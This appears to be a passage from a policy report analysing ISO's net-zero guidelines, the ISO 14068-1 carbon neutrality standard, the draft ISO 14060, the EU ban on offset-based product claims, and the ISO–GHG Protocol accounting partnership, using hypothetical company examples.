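According to Faint, the main audience for the guidelines was rule-makers. If SBTi, a stock exchange and a ministry all revised their criteria to match the guidelines, a company would face similar demands from each, even if it had never read them.

### Criteria from Race to Zero

Much of the content came from Race to Zero, which had tightened its own criteria five months earlier. Race to Zero's *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022) separates minimum conditions for members from more ambitious practices for leaders, and Race to Zero's *Interpretation Guide* (2022) explains how its expert reviewers apply them. Several provisions reappear in the ISO text:

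| Subject | Race to Zero, June 2022 | ISO, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Net-zero date | 2050 at the latest, for all greenhouse gases | The same |
| 2030 target | Fair share of a 50% global cut in CO2 | Fair share of a 50% global cut in all greenhouse gases |
| Transition plan | Public within 12 months of joining | Recommended, with no deadline |
| Lobbying | In line with net zero within 12 months of joining | None against climate ambition, with no deadline |
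| Methane | 34% cut by 2030, for leaders | At least 30% by 2030, as an option |
| Deforestation | None in supply chains by 2025 | The same, if relevant |
| Coal | Example dates of 2030 in OECD (mostly rich) countries and 2040 elsewhere | The same example dates |

ISO cites Race to Zero for the 2050 target. For other provisions, the evidence that ISO drew on Race to Zero is the wording. The two documents use almost identical language on deforestation.

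The ISO guidelines took over much of Race to Zero's content but made it less binding. Race to Zero was a voluntary campaign, and its minimum criteria were conditions of membership. Its expert group reviewed each partner initiative, the partners were responsible for their own members, and the campaign was working on a way to remove members who persistently failed to comply. ISO has no comparable power over companies that use its guidelines, and it turned the conditions into recommendations.

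Issuing guidelines rather than requirements probably made agreement easier. ISO's examples include an 80% cut in energy consumption by 2030 and tying 20% of executives' long-term pay to climate targets. Few companies would have accepted either as a requirement, and three months would have been little time to persuade them. IEMA describes the outcome as definitions "that everyone could live and work with".

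### Certification without a standard

The guidelines never use "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO standards, so an auditor has no requirements to check a company against. A company that says it "follows" the guidelines may have adopted all of them or only the convenient ones.

Certification firms have responded by writing their own schemes. BSI tells clients that they cannot obtain certification to the guidelines outside its Net Zero Pathway. Under the scheme, a company calculates its emissions using ISO 14064-1, ISO's standard for greenhouse gas inventories, and BSI verifies the figure under accreditation from UKAS. The company then carries out a reduction plan that follows the guidelines' main principles. The resulting certificate shows that the company met BSI's scheme, not that it conforms to an ISO standard.

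Projective Group was the first UK client to complete BSI's Net Zero Pathway verification, according to BSI's *First client in the UK achieves Net Zero Pathway verification*. The electric racing championship Formula E followed, as ESG Post reported in *Formula E becomes first sport to receive BSI Net Zero Pathway Certification*. By April 2025, NQA was promoting a similar service in its *Net Zero Aligned Webinar*.

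BSI convened the workshop that wrote the guidelines and now earns money by certifying companies to a scheme it built on them. This resembles SBTi's potential conflict of interest but is milder, because competitors can offer their own schemes and BSI did not control the text. ISO itself writes criteria but does not check companies against them, whereas its national members sometimes do both.

### Who has used the guidelines

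In *Net Zero Guidelines*, Barlow and Faint hoped that policymakers would compare their own guidance with the ISO text and revise that guidance where needed. There is little sign that they have, and no clear case of a government writing the guidelines into law or regulation. BSI adopted the guidelines as a British Standard, but they were the product of its own workshop.

More evidence exists for companies and private standard-setters, though most of it comes from BSI. In 2024 BSI published case studies of four early users, which Dike summarizes in *IWA 42:2022*. General Motors used the guidelines to reconsider which parts of its business its targets should cover and to explore five-year interim targets. Planet Mark, which runs sustainability programs for businesses, built the guidelines into its work with clients. Climate Action for Associations went furthest by including the guidelines in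 a private certification program for its member associations and requiring the interim targets that ISO only recommends.

BSI chose these four examples, so they are weak evidence of how common such use is. BSI's *IWA 42* page also mentions adoption by corporations at COP28, the 2023 climate conference, but does not name them. No public register records which companies follow the guidelines, whereas SBTi has a dashboard of validated targets.

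Companies that start with the guidelines may still end up using SBTi's standards. Carbon Market Institute's *ISO Net Zero Guidelines* (2024) describes the guidelines as a synthesis that directs users to existing standards, including SBTi's, at different stages of the work. For example, ISO explains what a science-based target should achieve but refers companies to SBTi for a method of calculating one.

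ISO itself has made the most use of the guidelines. According to Dike, it began turning them into ISO 14060 in June 2024, a standard that would allow independent parties to verify compliance.

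## ISO 14068-1: the carbon neutrality standard

When ISO published its net-zero guidelines in 2022, one of its working groups had already spent two years on a formal standard for an easier claim, carbon neutrality. That standard, ISO 14068-1, came out in November 2023. Unlike the guidelines, it went through ISO's committee system and a vote of its national members. It also replaced a British specification, PAS 2060, so the criteria for carbon neutrality moved from a national body to ISO.

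### From PAS 2060 to ISO

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a fast-track document that sponsoring organizations develop under BSI's rules to meet an immediate market need. BSI normally reviews a PAS within about two years to decide whether to revise it, withdraw it or turn it into a formal standard, according to Designing Buildings' *PAS 2060*. BSI announced PAS 2060 in October 2009 and published the first edition in April 2010. The second edition, BSI's *Specification for the demonstration of carbon neutrality* (2014), followed in April 2014.

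ISO set up its working group on carbon neutrality in 2020. More than 100 experts from 58 countries took part in at least one session, according to the German Environment Agency's *Setting a Standard for GHG-Neutrality* (2024), and national members approved the final draft in 2023. The group's convenor, Ian Byrne, also chaired the BSI committee that followed the work for Britain. In BSI's *ISO 14068-1:2023 Climate change management* (2024), he describes the new requirements as "very similar" to those of PAS 2060.

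BSI then phased out its own document, PAS 2060. *Climate change management* (BSI, 2023), the British edition of the new standard, set the withdrawal of PAS 2060 for 31 December 2025, though Keslio's *ISO 14068-1* dates the actual withdrawal to 1 December. BSI began verifying companies against the ISO standard in March 2024 and planned to stop offering PAS 2060 verification in January 2025 (BSI, 2024). A company can still use an old PAS 2060 opinion to support a claim about the period the opinion covered, but not about a later period.

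### From commitment to claim

The hypothetical furniture maker would start with a commitment from its top management. It would then choose the subject of the claim, either an organization or a product, which can be a service, building or event. If the firm applies the standard to only some of its activities, it has to explain what it left out, so that it cannot quietly pick the parts that are easiest to neutralize.

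The next step is to quantify the subject's carbon footprint, which is its emissions minus its removals. An organization's footprint covers direct emissions and significant indirect ones. A consumer product's footprint runs from raw materials to disposal. A firm that sells components to other businesses may stop at the factory gate, because it often can't know what happens to them afterwards. ISO has methods for both calculations, but a company may use another consistent method if it justifies the choice. One example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used private accounting standard.

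The firm then writes a carbon neutrality management plan, which sets short-term and long-term targets and a year by which only residual emissions will remain. The plan also lists the intended emission cuts, the number of carbon credits of each type, the staff and money available, and the indicators the firm will use to track progress.

It is less clear how ambitious the plan has to be. The British consultancy Auditel, in *PAS 2060 vs ISO 14068-1* (2024), interprets the standard as requiring plans in line with the 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement. But Auditel also notes that a company may depart from accepted science-based methods if it explains why. The German Environment Agency found no verifiable requirement for cuts in line with the agreement, so in practice a company sets its own pace and has to explain it.

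The company must first cut emissions, then increase removals within its value chain, and only then offset what is left. Hiring a contractor to do the most polluting work doesn't count as a cut unless total emissions fall. However, removals can take the place of some cuts, because ISO's definition of "carbon neutral" requires the footprint to have fallen through emission reductions or increased removals. A furniture maker with its own forests could therefore count some of the carbon its growing trees absorb against its emissions.

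Each credit a firm uses must represent a reduction or removal that has already happened and is real, measurable, permanent and additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the money from credits. The firm must retire its credits within 12 months of the end of the reporting period. According to Auditel, it cannot use credits more than five years old and must justify buying credits instead of making further cuts. At first, the firm can use any type of credit, including credits for avoided emissions. Once it is down to its residual emissions, it needs removal credits.

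Finally, the firm writes a report on its footprint, plan, cuts and credits. The report must disclose whether the firm still has emissions it could feasibly cut. Before claiming neutrality, the firm must publish a summary and have the information verified. The certification company LRQA verifies it in two stages, according to its *Carbon Neutrality to ISO 14068*. It first reviews the plan and report, then checks the emissions data, the credits and what the firm has done to carry out the plan. The verifier does not audit the projects behind the credits, so the credits' quality depends on the programs that issued them.

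### A 5% cut and 95,000 credits

Suppose the furniture maker emits 100,000 tonnes in its baseline year of 2026, cuts its emissions by 5% in 2027 and buys credits for the remaining 95,000 tonnes. It may call itself carbon neutral for 2027 if the cut is genuine and consistent with its plan, the credits meet the criteria, and the firm retires them by the end of 2028. It also needs the published summary and the verification.

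The standard sets no minimum cut. *Climate change management* (2023), ISO's web page for the standard, says that it provides a method, not specific emissions thresholds. A 1% cut with 99,000 credits could also qualify if it matched the firm's targets, though neither result would come close to net zero.

The claim covers only 2027. To claim neutrality for 2028, the firm has to measure its footprint again, buy new credits and remain on track to meet its long-term targets. Byrne writes that companies should not claim neutrality for a single year in isolation, although the standard accepts that emissions won't fall every year.

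Byrne also argues that cutting emissions is often cheaper than buying credits. That depends on the price of credits. If they cost $10 each, neutrality would cost the firm $950,000 for 2027, and each further tonne it cut would save it $10. The neutrality claim alone would then give it a financial reason to fix leaky steam pipes, but not to replace a boiler at $100 per tonne cut. Pressure to make the expensive cuts has to come from the plan, whose targets the firm chose.

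A growing firm may have even more room. If the furniture maker produced 20% more sofas and its emissions rose by 5%, emissions per sofa would fall by 12.5%. Auditel reads the standard as accepting such intensity reductions if the company explains how it will make absolute cuts in the long term. On that reading, the firm could claim neutrality with emissions of 105,000 tonnes, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires the footprint itself to have fallen.

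Under PAS 2060, the firm could have claimed neutrality for 2026 without any cut, by buying 100,000 credits and stating that it intended to reduce its emissions. Auditel lists this and several other differences:

| Subject | PAS 2060 | ISO 14068-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | Could rest entirely on credits | Requires an actual reduction |
| Cuts made before the first period | Could count | Do not count |
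| Reason for buying credits instead of cutting more | Not required | Required |
| Intensity reductions | Allowed | Allowed with an explanation |
| Contents of the plan | 5 elements | About 13 elements |

Byrne's "very similar" is a fair description for a company that had used PAS 2060 for several years, because PAS 2060 also required reductions after the first period. The change matters more for newcomers, who can no longer claim neutrality in their first year just by buying carbon credits. In the example, though, they only have to cut as much as they had already planned.

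### Is a strict rule for a loose claim better than none?

Byrne supports the standard because many companies have claimed neutrality with little or no evidence, or after buying a few credits, and the standard requires them to show real reductions and a plan for more. He also thinks companies find it hard to work toward a net-zero target decades away without some recognition on the way, and that credits can help finance climate projects in developing countries. The German Environment Agency says the standard gives companies, courts and consumers agreed terms, which they lacked before, and gives verifiers a checklist.

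Martellucci, Ruiz and Paloumbi (2024), in *ISO Net Zero Guidelines vs. ISO carbon neutrality standard*, argue that companies should not use ISO 14068-1, even as an intermediate stage on the way to net zero. They write for the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS), an environmental group that took part in ISO's working group. They think no company or product can be climate neutral, so better credits and paperwork cannot make the claim true. They compared the standard with the recommendations of the UN expert group on net-zero pledges and found that it fully matched them on only two of eight criteria. They also object to claims about single products, because a company can advertise one product, such as a sofa, as carbon neutral and distract attention from the emissions of the rest of its business.

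The German Environment Agency accepts the idea of a standard but finds this one too weak. A company whose business depends on fossil fuels can conform to it. Even in the long run, the company only has to make cuts that are "economically feasible", which the agency considers a loophole for unambitious plans. The agency also worries about double counting. If the furniture maker buys credits from a forest project in Kenya, Kenya may count the same tonnes toward its own climate target. A country can use a bookkeeping entry called a corresponding adjustment to give up its right to count them, but ISO mentions this only in a note and does not require it.

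Supporters and critics have both overstated their case. The standard requires companies to make some reduction in their footprint, although ECOS claims in a press release that they do not have to reduce their emissions. Companies may then offset everything they have not yet cut, including emissions they could feasibly avoid, although BSI tells buyers on its product page that the standard restricts offsetting to residual emissions.

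Much of the disagreement is about what people understand by "carbon neutral". An investor or a purchasing department can learn from the report that the furniture maker still emits 95,000 tonnes. A shopper who sees only the label may reasonably conclude that the sofa has no effect on the climate. The standard is therefore easier to defend for claims in company reports than for claims on products. Martellucci and colleagues prefer "contribution claims", in which a company announces that it has paid for climate action elsewhere but does not subtract the result from its own emissions. The furniture maker could describe the same 95,000 credits this way without calling itself neutral.

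### The EU ban on offset-based product claims

The argument that companies will claim neutrality anyway is now much weaker in the European Union. Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, has applied since 27 September 2026. It bans companies from claiming, on the basis of offsetting, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive impact in terms of greenhouse gas emissions. The ban is on the EU's list of commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a company cannot defend the claim by showing that its credits are good or that it conforms to ISO 14068-1.

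If the furniture maker cuts the footprint of a sofa from 100 kg to 95 kg and offsets the rest, it can meet the ISO standard and still break EU law by advertising a "carbon neutral sofa" to consumers. BSI had presented the standard as an answer to the coming EU rules, which it described as a ban on neutrality claims that companies couldn't prove. But the rules ban offset-based claims about products even when companies can prove them.

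The ban covers only some uses of the standard. The furniture maker could still say that the company as a whole was carbon neutral in 2027, subject to the EU's general rules against misleading consumers. But if it printed that statement on a sofa, a court might well treat it as a claim about the sofa. The firm could also advertise its support for a forest project, provided it did not suggest that the project cancelled out the product's emissions. Martellucci and colleagues explain that the EU requires promises about future performance to be backed by a realistic plan, feasible targets and regular reviews by independent experts. A management plan written for ISO 14068-1 could help a company meet those conditions.

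EU negotiators agreed on the directive in September 2023, two months before ISO published its standard. The EU still formally adopted the directive the following February, banning product claims that the new standard explained how to make. The German Environment Agency recommended that judges in greenwashing cases look beyond verified conformity with the standard and also ask whether a company was making ambitious emissions cuts and phasing out fossil fuels.

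### A new title in 2026

The German Environment Agency urged ISO to revise the standard as soon as possible, with better provisions on residual emissions and removals. ISO started a revision in 2026, but its draft, *Climate change management* (2026), describes the revision as minor and lists two changes, a new title and the removal of the part number. ISO registered the draft in May as a Final Draft International Standard, ISO/FDIS 14068, and national members voted on it from 11 June to 6 August.

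The 2023 title was "Climate change management — Transition to net zero — Part 1: Carbon neutrality". ISO's committee had added the reference to net zero only days before publication. The new title drops that reference, which suits the content better because the standard has no net-zero requirements. The definition of "carbon neutral" is the same, and the standard still sets no minimum cut in emissions.

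*Climate change management* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the revision to 8 May, five days before ISO registered the final draft. Members can no longer change the technical content at the final-draft stage, so critics had no chance to propose stricter requirements. In August, Keslio reported that the new edition was due in September and would replace ISO 14068-1.

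### Who uses it

Several national bodies have adopted the standard, including BSI on the day of publication and Spain's UNE, which published its edition in October 2025, according to UNE's *Global Carbon Neutrality Standard* (2025). BSI, LRQA and NQA all offer to verify companies' claims. The withdrawal of PAS 2060, which Auditel describes as widely used, gives its former users a strong reason to switch.

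This is evidence that the standard is available, but gives little evidence of how many companies have made a claim under it. There is no public count comparable to SBTi's dashboard of validated targets. The EU ban has probably made the standard less attractive to companies that sell to European consumers, although they can still use it for claims about the whole organization.

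## ISO 14060: the draft net-zero standard

In June 2024 ISO announced that it would turn its 2022 guidelines into a standard with checkable requirements, ISO 14060. It opened the Draft International Standard for comments and votes on 17 June 2026. Any of the draft's requirements may change before publication.

### From the guidelines to a vote

BSI and ICONTEC, the British and Colombian standards bodies that had steered the guidelines, jointly lead the working group. It has hundreds of members, and ISO (2026) calls it one of the largest in the organization's history. Over two years the group held 15 international meetings totalling 41 days. It produced two working drafts and a committee draft, and dealt with almost 5,000 comments from ISO's members, according to ISO's consultation guide.

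National members had until 9 September 2026 to vote on the draft. The next day the project moved to ISO's "close of voting" stage, which does not show whether the draft passed. In Trellis' *ISO's new net-zero standard is here*, Noelia Garcia Nebra, ISO's head of sustainability, called the timeline hard to predict because the working group has to address every comment that members sent in with their votes. ESG Dive reported that the final standard was due in 2027. It will replace the 2022 guidelines.

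The draft still needs editing as well as agreement. One worked example lists a steelmaker's emissions as 22 million tonnes in the text and 21 million in the table.

The draft of ISO 14060 requires companies to set long-term and interim targets for all three scopes, and its rules for setting them are among the most detailed in the document. Garcia Nebra, however, told ESG Dive that ISO 14060 "is not a target-setting standard" but one that helps organizations develop their own transition plans. She may have meant that ISO does not calculate targets for companies.

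### Tests for a pathway

A company begins with a net-zero pathway, which is a projection of how emissions fall over time in the world, a country or an industry. It then derives its own targets from that pathway. To prevent companies from choosing whatever projection suits them, ISO sets seven tests. The pathway must:

- suit the company's industry and region;
- come from an independent third party that took climate science into account;
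- have gone through peer review or a similar independent review;
- undergo further review at regular intervals;
- avoid relying on new technology that scientists seriously doubt can expand fast enough;
- rest on assumptions and calculations that anyone can read free of charge;
- fit into a global total, so that the emissions of all industries and countries add up to a carbon budget in line with the Paris Agreement.

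The last test matters most because, without it, steelmakers, airlines and farmers could each follow a pathway that gave their own industry a generous share of emissions, and the shares could add up to far more than the atmosphere can take. ISO lists the Net Zero by 2050 scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, as one eligible pathway.

If several pathways pass, the company picks one and explains its choice, so it can pick the most lenient. If no independent pathway exists for its industry, it may use one from its trade association if that pathway meets the same tests. It is hard to see how a trade association could pass the independence test, and ISO should clarify this in the final text.

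The draft currently recommends fairness between countries but does not require it. A company must disclose whether its pathway takes fairness into account, but ISO notes that most mainstream industry pathways only minimize cost. Many companies will therefore meet the requirement by disclosing that their pathway does not consider fairness.

The company next sets a long-term target and interim targets. The first interim target can be at most five years away, and later ones at most 10 years apart. A company that set its targets in 2027 could choose 2032, 2042 and 2050. The 2022 guidelines recommended interim targets every two to five years. The draft allows longer gaps but makes its limits mandatory.

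### A budget for direct emissions

Suppose a brickworks emitted 100,000 tonnes from its own kilns in 2020 and plans to emit 10,000 in 2050. If its emissions fall evenly, they average 55,000 tonnes a year and total 1,650,000 over the 30 years. If they stay at 100,000 tonnes a year until 2040 and then fall evenly to 10,000, they total 2,000,000 in the first 20 years and 550,000 in the last 10. The second plan therefore emits 2,550,000 tonnes, 55% more than the first, although both reach the same level in 2050.

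Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so warming depends mainly on the total emitted over time. The draft standard therefore requires each company to set a budget for its cumulative Scope 1 emissions up to the target year and to stay within it.

An annex to the draft explains how to calculate the budget. It starts from the IEA scenario, in which the main energy-using sectors emit 460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050. Dividing a sector's share of that total by its 2020 emissions gives a "budget factor", the number of years the sector could keep emitting at its 2020 rate before using up its share. The factor is 10.2 for electricity and heat, 18.1 for industry and 27.5 for aviation. A company multiplies its own 2020 emissions by its sector's factor. The brickworks gets 100,000 × 18.1, or 1,810,000 tonnes. The gradual plan fits within this budget, but the delayed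 one exceeds it by 740,000 tonnes.

The budget runs from 2020 no matter when the company sets its targets. If the brickworks emitted 100,000 tonnes in each of the seven years from 2020 to 2026, it would have 1,110,000 tonnes left for 2027 to 2050. A straight-line decline to 10,000 tonnes in 2050 would add up to about 1,275,000 tonnes, so the brickworks would have to make bigger cuts in the early years.

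Companies in poorer countries get more time. The method stretches the IEA schedule to 2060 or 2070 for countries with later net-zero dates, and assigns a date by income level to countries that have none. India's 2070 target raises the factor for industry to 29.5. An Indian brickworks with the same emissions would have a budget of 2,950,000 tonnes until 2070. It could follow the delayed plan to 2050, emit 10,000 tonnes a year for another 20 years and still stay within that budget.

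This extra room allows more warming. ISO's budgets for all countries add up to 570 billion tonnes, excluding land-use change. The draft allows about 20 billion more for land-use change, which brings the total close to the 600 billion it uses as the global budget from 2020. ISO estimates that this budget gives a 50% chance of limiting peak warming to about 1.6°C. The draft also states a goal of 1.5°C by the end of the century with little or no overshoot, which is compatible with a 1.6°C peak only if temperatures fall afterward.

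Multiplying by 2020 emissions also rewards companies that polluted more that year. If a rival brickworks had already halved its emissions by 2020 while making as many bricks, it would get half the budget. A second method in the annex partly avoids this problem by using emissions per unit of output. In ISO's example, one power company starts at 800 kg of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour and another at 200 kg, and both must reach 3 kg by 2050. The first gets a budget equal to about 10 years of its 2020 emissions, while the second, which plans to quadruple its output, gets almost 12 years' worth. This method suits growing companies better, but it depends on their own growth forecasts, so ISO recommends recalculating the budget as actual figures come in.

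The brickworks' final 10,000 tonnes are 10% of its 2020 emissions, whereas the IEA scenario leaves industry as a whole with about 6%. A company that expects to exceed the residual level in its pathway must publish a feasibility analysis. The company can give technical reasons, backed by a survey of available solutions and a comparison of their costs with the cost of removals. It can also give economic reasons, for example that it is making losses and cannot afford further cuts. ISO describes residual emissions as those that "literally cannot be eliminated", but under the economic test a struggling firm could count emissions as residual that a profitable competitor had already eliminated.

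### Scope 3 thresholds that companies set themselves

The draft does not require a budget for Scope 2 or Scope 3. For Scope 2, a company must set its long-term target using the average emissions of the local grid. For earlier years, it sets targets for its use of low-carbon energy and may count energy contracts toward them.

A company's long-term Scope 3 target must cover all its Scope 3 emissions, but its interim targets only need to cover "significant" ones. The company ranks each source of emissions by size and by how much influence it has over the source, using thresholds it sets itself. A source needs an interim target if it ranks high on both, or if it ranks high on one and meets a secondary criterion, such as posing a business risk or resulting from outsourced work. Companies can only understate their influence so far, because emissions from suppliers and other business partners always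 count as ones they can influence, but there is no similar limit on how they set the size threshold.

Suppose that 6,000 of the hypothetical furniture maker's 75,000 tonnes of Scope 3 emissions, or 8%, come from old sofas in landfills and incinerators. The firm has little influence over how customers throw them away, and no secondary criterion applies. If the firm sets its size threshold at 5%, disposal counts as a large source and needs at least an activity target, such as the number of old sofas the firm will take back. If the threshold is 10%, disposal ranks low on both size and influence, and the firm can leave it out of its interim targets.

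A firm can use either threshold under the draft if it explains its choice. It must also publish the share of Scope 3 emissions it has excluded from its targets, so a critic could see the effect of a high threshold. But the draft sets no minimum coverage, so a checker could not reject the targets for covering too little. ISO acknowledges that methods for turning industry pathways into Scope 3 targets are still developing, which may help explain why it left so much to companies.

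### What credits can and can't do

Companies cannot count carbon credits toward their reduction targets, but ISO allows several other uses, including preparing for the removals a company will need at its net-zero date. The company must set removal milestones that start within five years of setting its targets. The first can be modest, such as a feasibility study, provided the later ones lead to full coverage. By the net-zero date, the carbon must stay stored for at least 100 years. A company that expects a shorter period can make up the difference with insurance or a reserve of spare credits. The 2022 guidelines asked for storage that lasts about as long as the gas would have stayed in the air. The draft is less demanding, because part of any carbon dioxide release stays there for thousands of years.

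Companies must also set aside money for climate action and disclose how the amount compares with their remaining emissions. They may spend it on credits of any type. ISO suggests an internal carbon fee that eventually covers all remaining emissions, but does not set a minimum. A token sum could therefore meet the requirement, although the company would have to publish the amount and explain it.

### Four claims

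Companies that meet the requirements can make one of four claims, each of which builds on the one before. ISO prescribes the wording as well as the conditions:

| Claim | Main condition | Short form of the claim | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | Promise to reach net zero by a set date | "commits to set a net zero target" | 2 years |
| Transition plan | Emissions inventory, targets and public plan | "committed to implementing a net zero aligned transition plan", with a date | 5 years |
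| Progress | Success in meeting the first interim targets | "on a net zero aligned pathway" | 5 years, renewable |
| Achievement | Removals that balance all residual emissions | "achieved net zero" | Evidence needed every year |

Companies that have only promised to reach net zero can often sound much like companies with results, and the prescribed wording fixes this. A firm at the first or second stage is not allowed to suggest that it is already on a pathway to net zero, and it must link its claim to a public report.

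Only companies without an existing net-zero or carbon neutrality goal can use the aspiration claim, which excludes many large companies. Companies that already have such a goal must go straight to the second stage and produce a plan.

The time limits are less strict than the table suggests, because companies can get extensions. A newcomer that made its aspiration claim in 2027 could take an extra year and publish its plan in 2030. Its first interim target would fall due in 2035. If it missed that target but met certain conditions, it could keep its claim for up to three more years. It could therefore refer to ISO 14060 in its publicity for 11 years without meeting any emissions target, but it would have to report every year and admit publicly that it had missed the target.

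### After a missed target

A company that misses an interim target must meet three conditions to stay within the system. Its emissions must have fallen in each scope since the previous target date, or since the base year if this is its first target. It must have carried out its transition plan, except where events beyond its control made an action impossible. It must also pay for climate action to address its excess emissions.

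What happens next depends on the size of the miss:

- If the company has exceeded only its interim Scope 1 budget, it must publish a plan and show that it can still stay within its total budget.
- If it can stay within that budget and has exceeded its Scope 2 or 3 target by no more than 25%, it enters an "adjustment period" of up to three years. It keeps its claim but must state how far it missed the target.
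- If it can no longer stay within its Scope 1 budget, or has exceeded another target by more than 25%, it loses the claim. It then has 12 months to produce a recovery plan, with evidence that it has the money to carry it out, and up to three years to get back on its pathway.

A company can use at most two adjustment or recovery periods, and not for two targets in a row.

The 25% limit is much looser than it sounds because ISO measures the miss against the target level of emissions, not the promised cut. Suppose the furniture maker promises to reduce its Scope 3 emissions from 75,000 tonnes to 60,000 in five years but only reaches 74,000. It has made just 7% of the promised cut (1,000 of 15,000 tonnes), but its emissions are only 23% above the target, so it can keep its claim if it meets the other conditions. In ISO's own example, a company promises to cut its Scope 3 emissions from 150 million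 tonnes to 120 million and reaches 142 million. It keeps its claim because it misses the target by 18%, although it has made only about a quarter of the promised cut.

The rule is more lenient towards companies that promise smaller cuts. If a company promises a cut of 20% or less, the 25% margin extends to its starting level, so any reduction is enough. A company that promises to halve its emissions has to deliver at least three-quarters of the cut. ISO could remove this bias by measuring the shortfall as a share of the promised cut.

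Paying for the excess emissions is also fairly easy. At $10 a credit, it would cost the furniture maker $140,000 to cover the 14,000 tonnes by which it exceeded its target in the final year. If its emissions fell evenly, it emitted about 42,000 tonnes more than planned over the five years, but the requirement covers only the final year. The firm still has to disclose the miss and catch up, but the credits help it keep a claim that it would otherwise lose.

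The condition that the company must have carried out its plan could be much harder to meet. A firm that achieved 7% of its promised cut would need a convincing explanation, and how strong it must be depends on who judges it.

### Who checks the claims

Every claim needs validation or verification, but clause 15 of the draft lets the company choose whether to do this itself, ask a party such as a customer, or hire an independent firm. The company has this choice because ISO, under its neutrality principle, cannot mandate any one type of check.

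The draft does not require independent verification, but its publicity has obscured this. ISO describes ISO 14060 as the first international "independently verifiable" standard of its kind, and BSI's *World's first net zero alignment standard opens for consultation* (2026) uses the same phrase. The phrase is accurate, because an independent firm could check a company against the requirements, but it is easy to misread "verifiable" as "verified". Trellis wrongly told readers that companies using the standard "will require independent verification for approval". ISO does not approve companies either. Garcia Nebra was more careful, telling ESG Dive that a third party "can" validate and verify claims.

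The draft standard requires independent checks only for removal credits, which an accredited body must verify before they are issued. A company could therefore check its own emissions cut from 100,000 tonnes to 10,000, while an accredited body checked the credits for the remaining 10,000.

The main arguments for letting companies choose whether to get an outside audit are cost and reach. Outside audits are expensive, and accredited auditors may be hard to find in some countries. Garcia Nebra told Trellis that ISO's "big proposition" is scalability, meaning a standard that any organization can use. Kennedy of SBTi told ESG Dive that the draft would particularly help companies new to climate action and those in developing economies. Companies that check themselves still have to follow a recognized verification standard, and governments, lenders and customers can insist on an outside audit where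 they think it is worth the money.

The cost of an audit is a weaker reason to let small firms check their own claims than it first appears. An annex offers them simpler methods, such as reporting every three years and setting targets only for their largest Scope 3 sources, but a firm that relies on these methods can't claim to conform to the standard. To make that claim, a workshop with 20 employees needs the same Scope 1 budget, Scope 3 inventory and transition plan as a multinational, so the audit would be only part of its expense. Companies of every size can also choose to check their own claims, including an oil company that could easily afford an audit.

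The main argument against the choice is that many of the requirements call for judgment. Someone has to decide whether a Scope 3 threshold is reasonable, whether a further cut is infeasible, and whether events beyond the company's control prevented it from carrying out its plan. An employee who makes these decisions has a reason to favor the company. A customer may not be much stricter, because a supplier's emissions are part of the customer's Scope 3 total, and both look better if the supplier appears to be on track.

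ISO relies on disclosure to deal with this. A company must say in its claim how the claim was checked, and the suggested wording identifies the checker as an accredited body, a party in the value chain or the company itself. This helps an investor who reads the whole statement, but many readers will stop at the prominent part, "on a net zero aligned pathway", which is the same in all three cases.

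ISO could make it clearer which claims have been independently checked without requiring an audit. It already prescribes the short form of each claim, so it could add "self-declared" wherever no independent party has checked the claim. Regulators who refer to the standard could require independent checks for the claims that matter most. Relying on an internal check does little harm when a company states an aspiration, which is little more than a promise and a date, but is much harder to defend when a large company announces that it has achieved net zero.

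## The joint accounting standards of ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

ISO wrote its net-zero criteria separately from SBTi, so companies will have two sets to choose from. For counting emissions, which a company has to do before it can set any target, ISO is instead merging its standards with those of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private body whose methods most large companies already use.

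The World Resources Institute (WRI), later a founder of SBTi, started the Protocol in 1998 with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a business association. Governments were deadlocked over corporate emissions reporting, and the founders wanted a counterpart to financial accounting rules, as Cullenward (2026) recounts in *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*. They consulted numerous firms, campaign groups and government agencies, according to *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*. The Protocol still has no legal form of its own, and its staff work for either WRI or WBCSD.

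According to World Resources Institute's *WRI Welcomes New Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* (2026), 97% of S&P 500 companies that report to the disclosure system CDP use the Protocol. SBTi's targets are based on it, and the European Union and California have built it into their disclosure rules.

### Three correct totals for one company

ISO 14064-1, ISO's inventory standard, differs from the Protocol in what it lets a company leave out. The Protocol's Corporate Standard requires Scopes 1 and 2 and makes Scope 3 optional, although companies can also follow a separate Scope 3 Standard that requires it. Under ISO 14064-1, a company must set criteria for which indirect emissions are significant and count all that meet them, unless it can justify an omission.

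The hypothetical furniture maker emits 100,000 tonnes, of which 75,000 are Scope 3. It can report 25,000 tonnes under the Corporate Standard alone. If it adds the Scope 3 Standard, it reports 100,000. If its ISO criteria exclude minor sources totalling 5,000 tonnes, it reports 95,000. A customer comparing one firm's 25,000 with another's 95,000 could not tell which emitted more.

Detterman (2025), in *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards*, says that the two sets of standards also differ in their guidance on verification and that the differences confuse users. ISO's draft net-zero standard accepts either accounting method.

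### The terms of the partnership

On 9 September 2025, GHG Protocol (2025) announced that it and ISO would combine their main standards and publish them under both names. The corporate standard will merge ISO 14064-1 with the Protocol's Corporate Standard, Scope 2 Guidance and Scope 3 Standard. A separate product standard will merge ISO 14067, on the carbon footprint of products, with the Protocol's product standard. They also plan to align their rules for individual projects, such as those that generate carbon credits. The agreement excludes the Protocol's guidance on farming, forests and removals.

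The Protocol leads the work on the corporate text. ISO's experts join its technical working groups, and ISO becomes a non-voting observer on its Independent Standards Board, which decides what goes into the Protocol's standards. For the product text, however, GHG Protocol (2025) announced on 27 October that an existing ISO working group would expand into a joint one, with experts from both organizations.

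Under its December terms of reference, the joint group cannot take votes (GHG Protocol, 2025). If its members cannot agree, the dispute goes to the Protocol's Board and ISO's subcommittee on greenhouse gases, and from there to the top committee of each organization. A finished draft needs separate approval from each organization. Two-thirds of the Protocol's Board must vote for it, and a Steering Committee must confirm that the Board followed the rules. ISO's national members vote on it in their usual ballots.

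Either organization can therefore block a joint text. Asked in its FAQ what would happen if the two could not align their standards, GHG Protocol replies only that each keeps the final decision on adoption.

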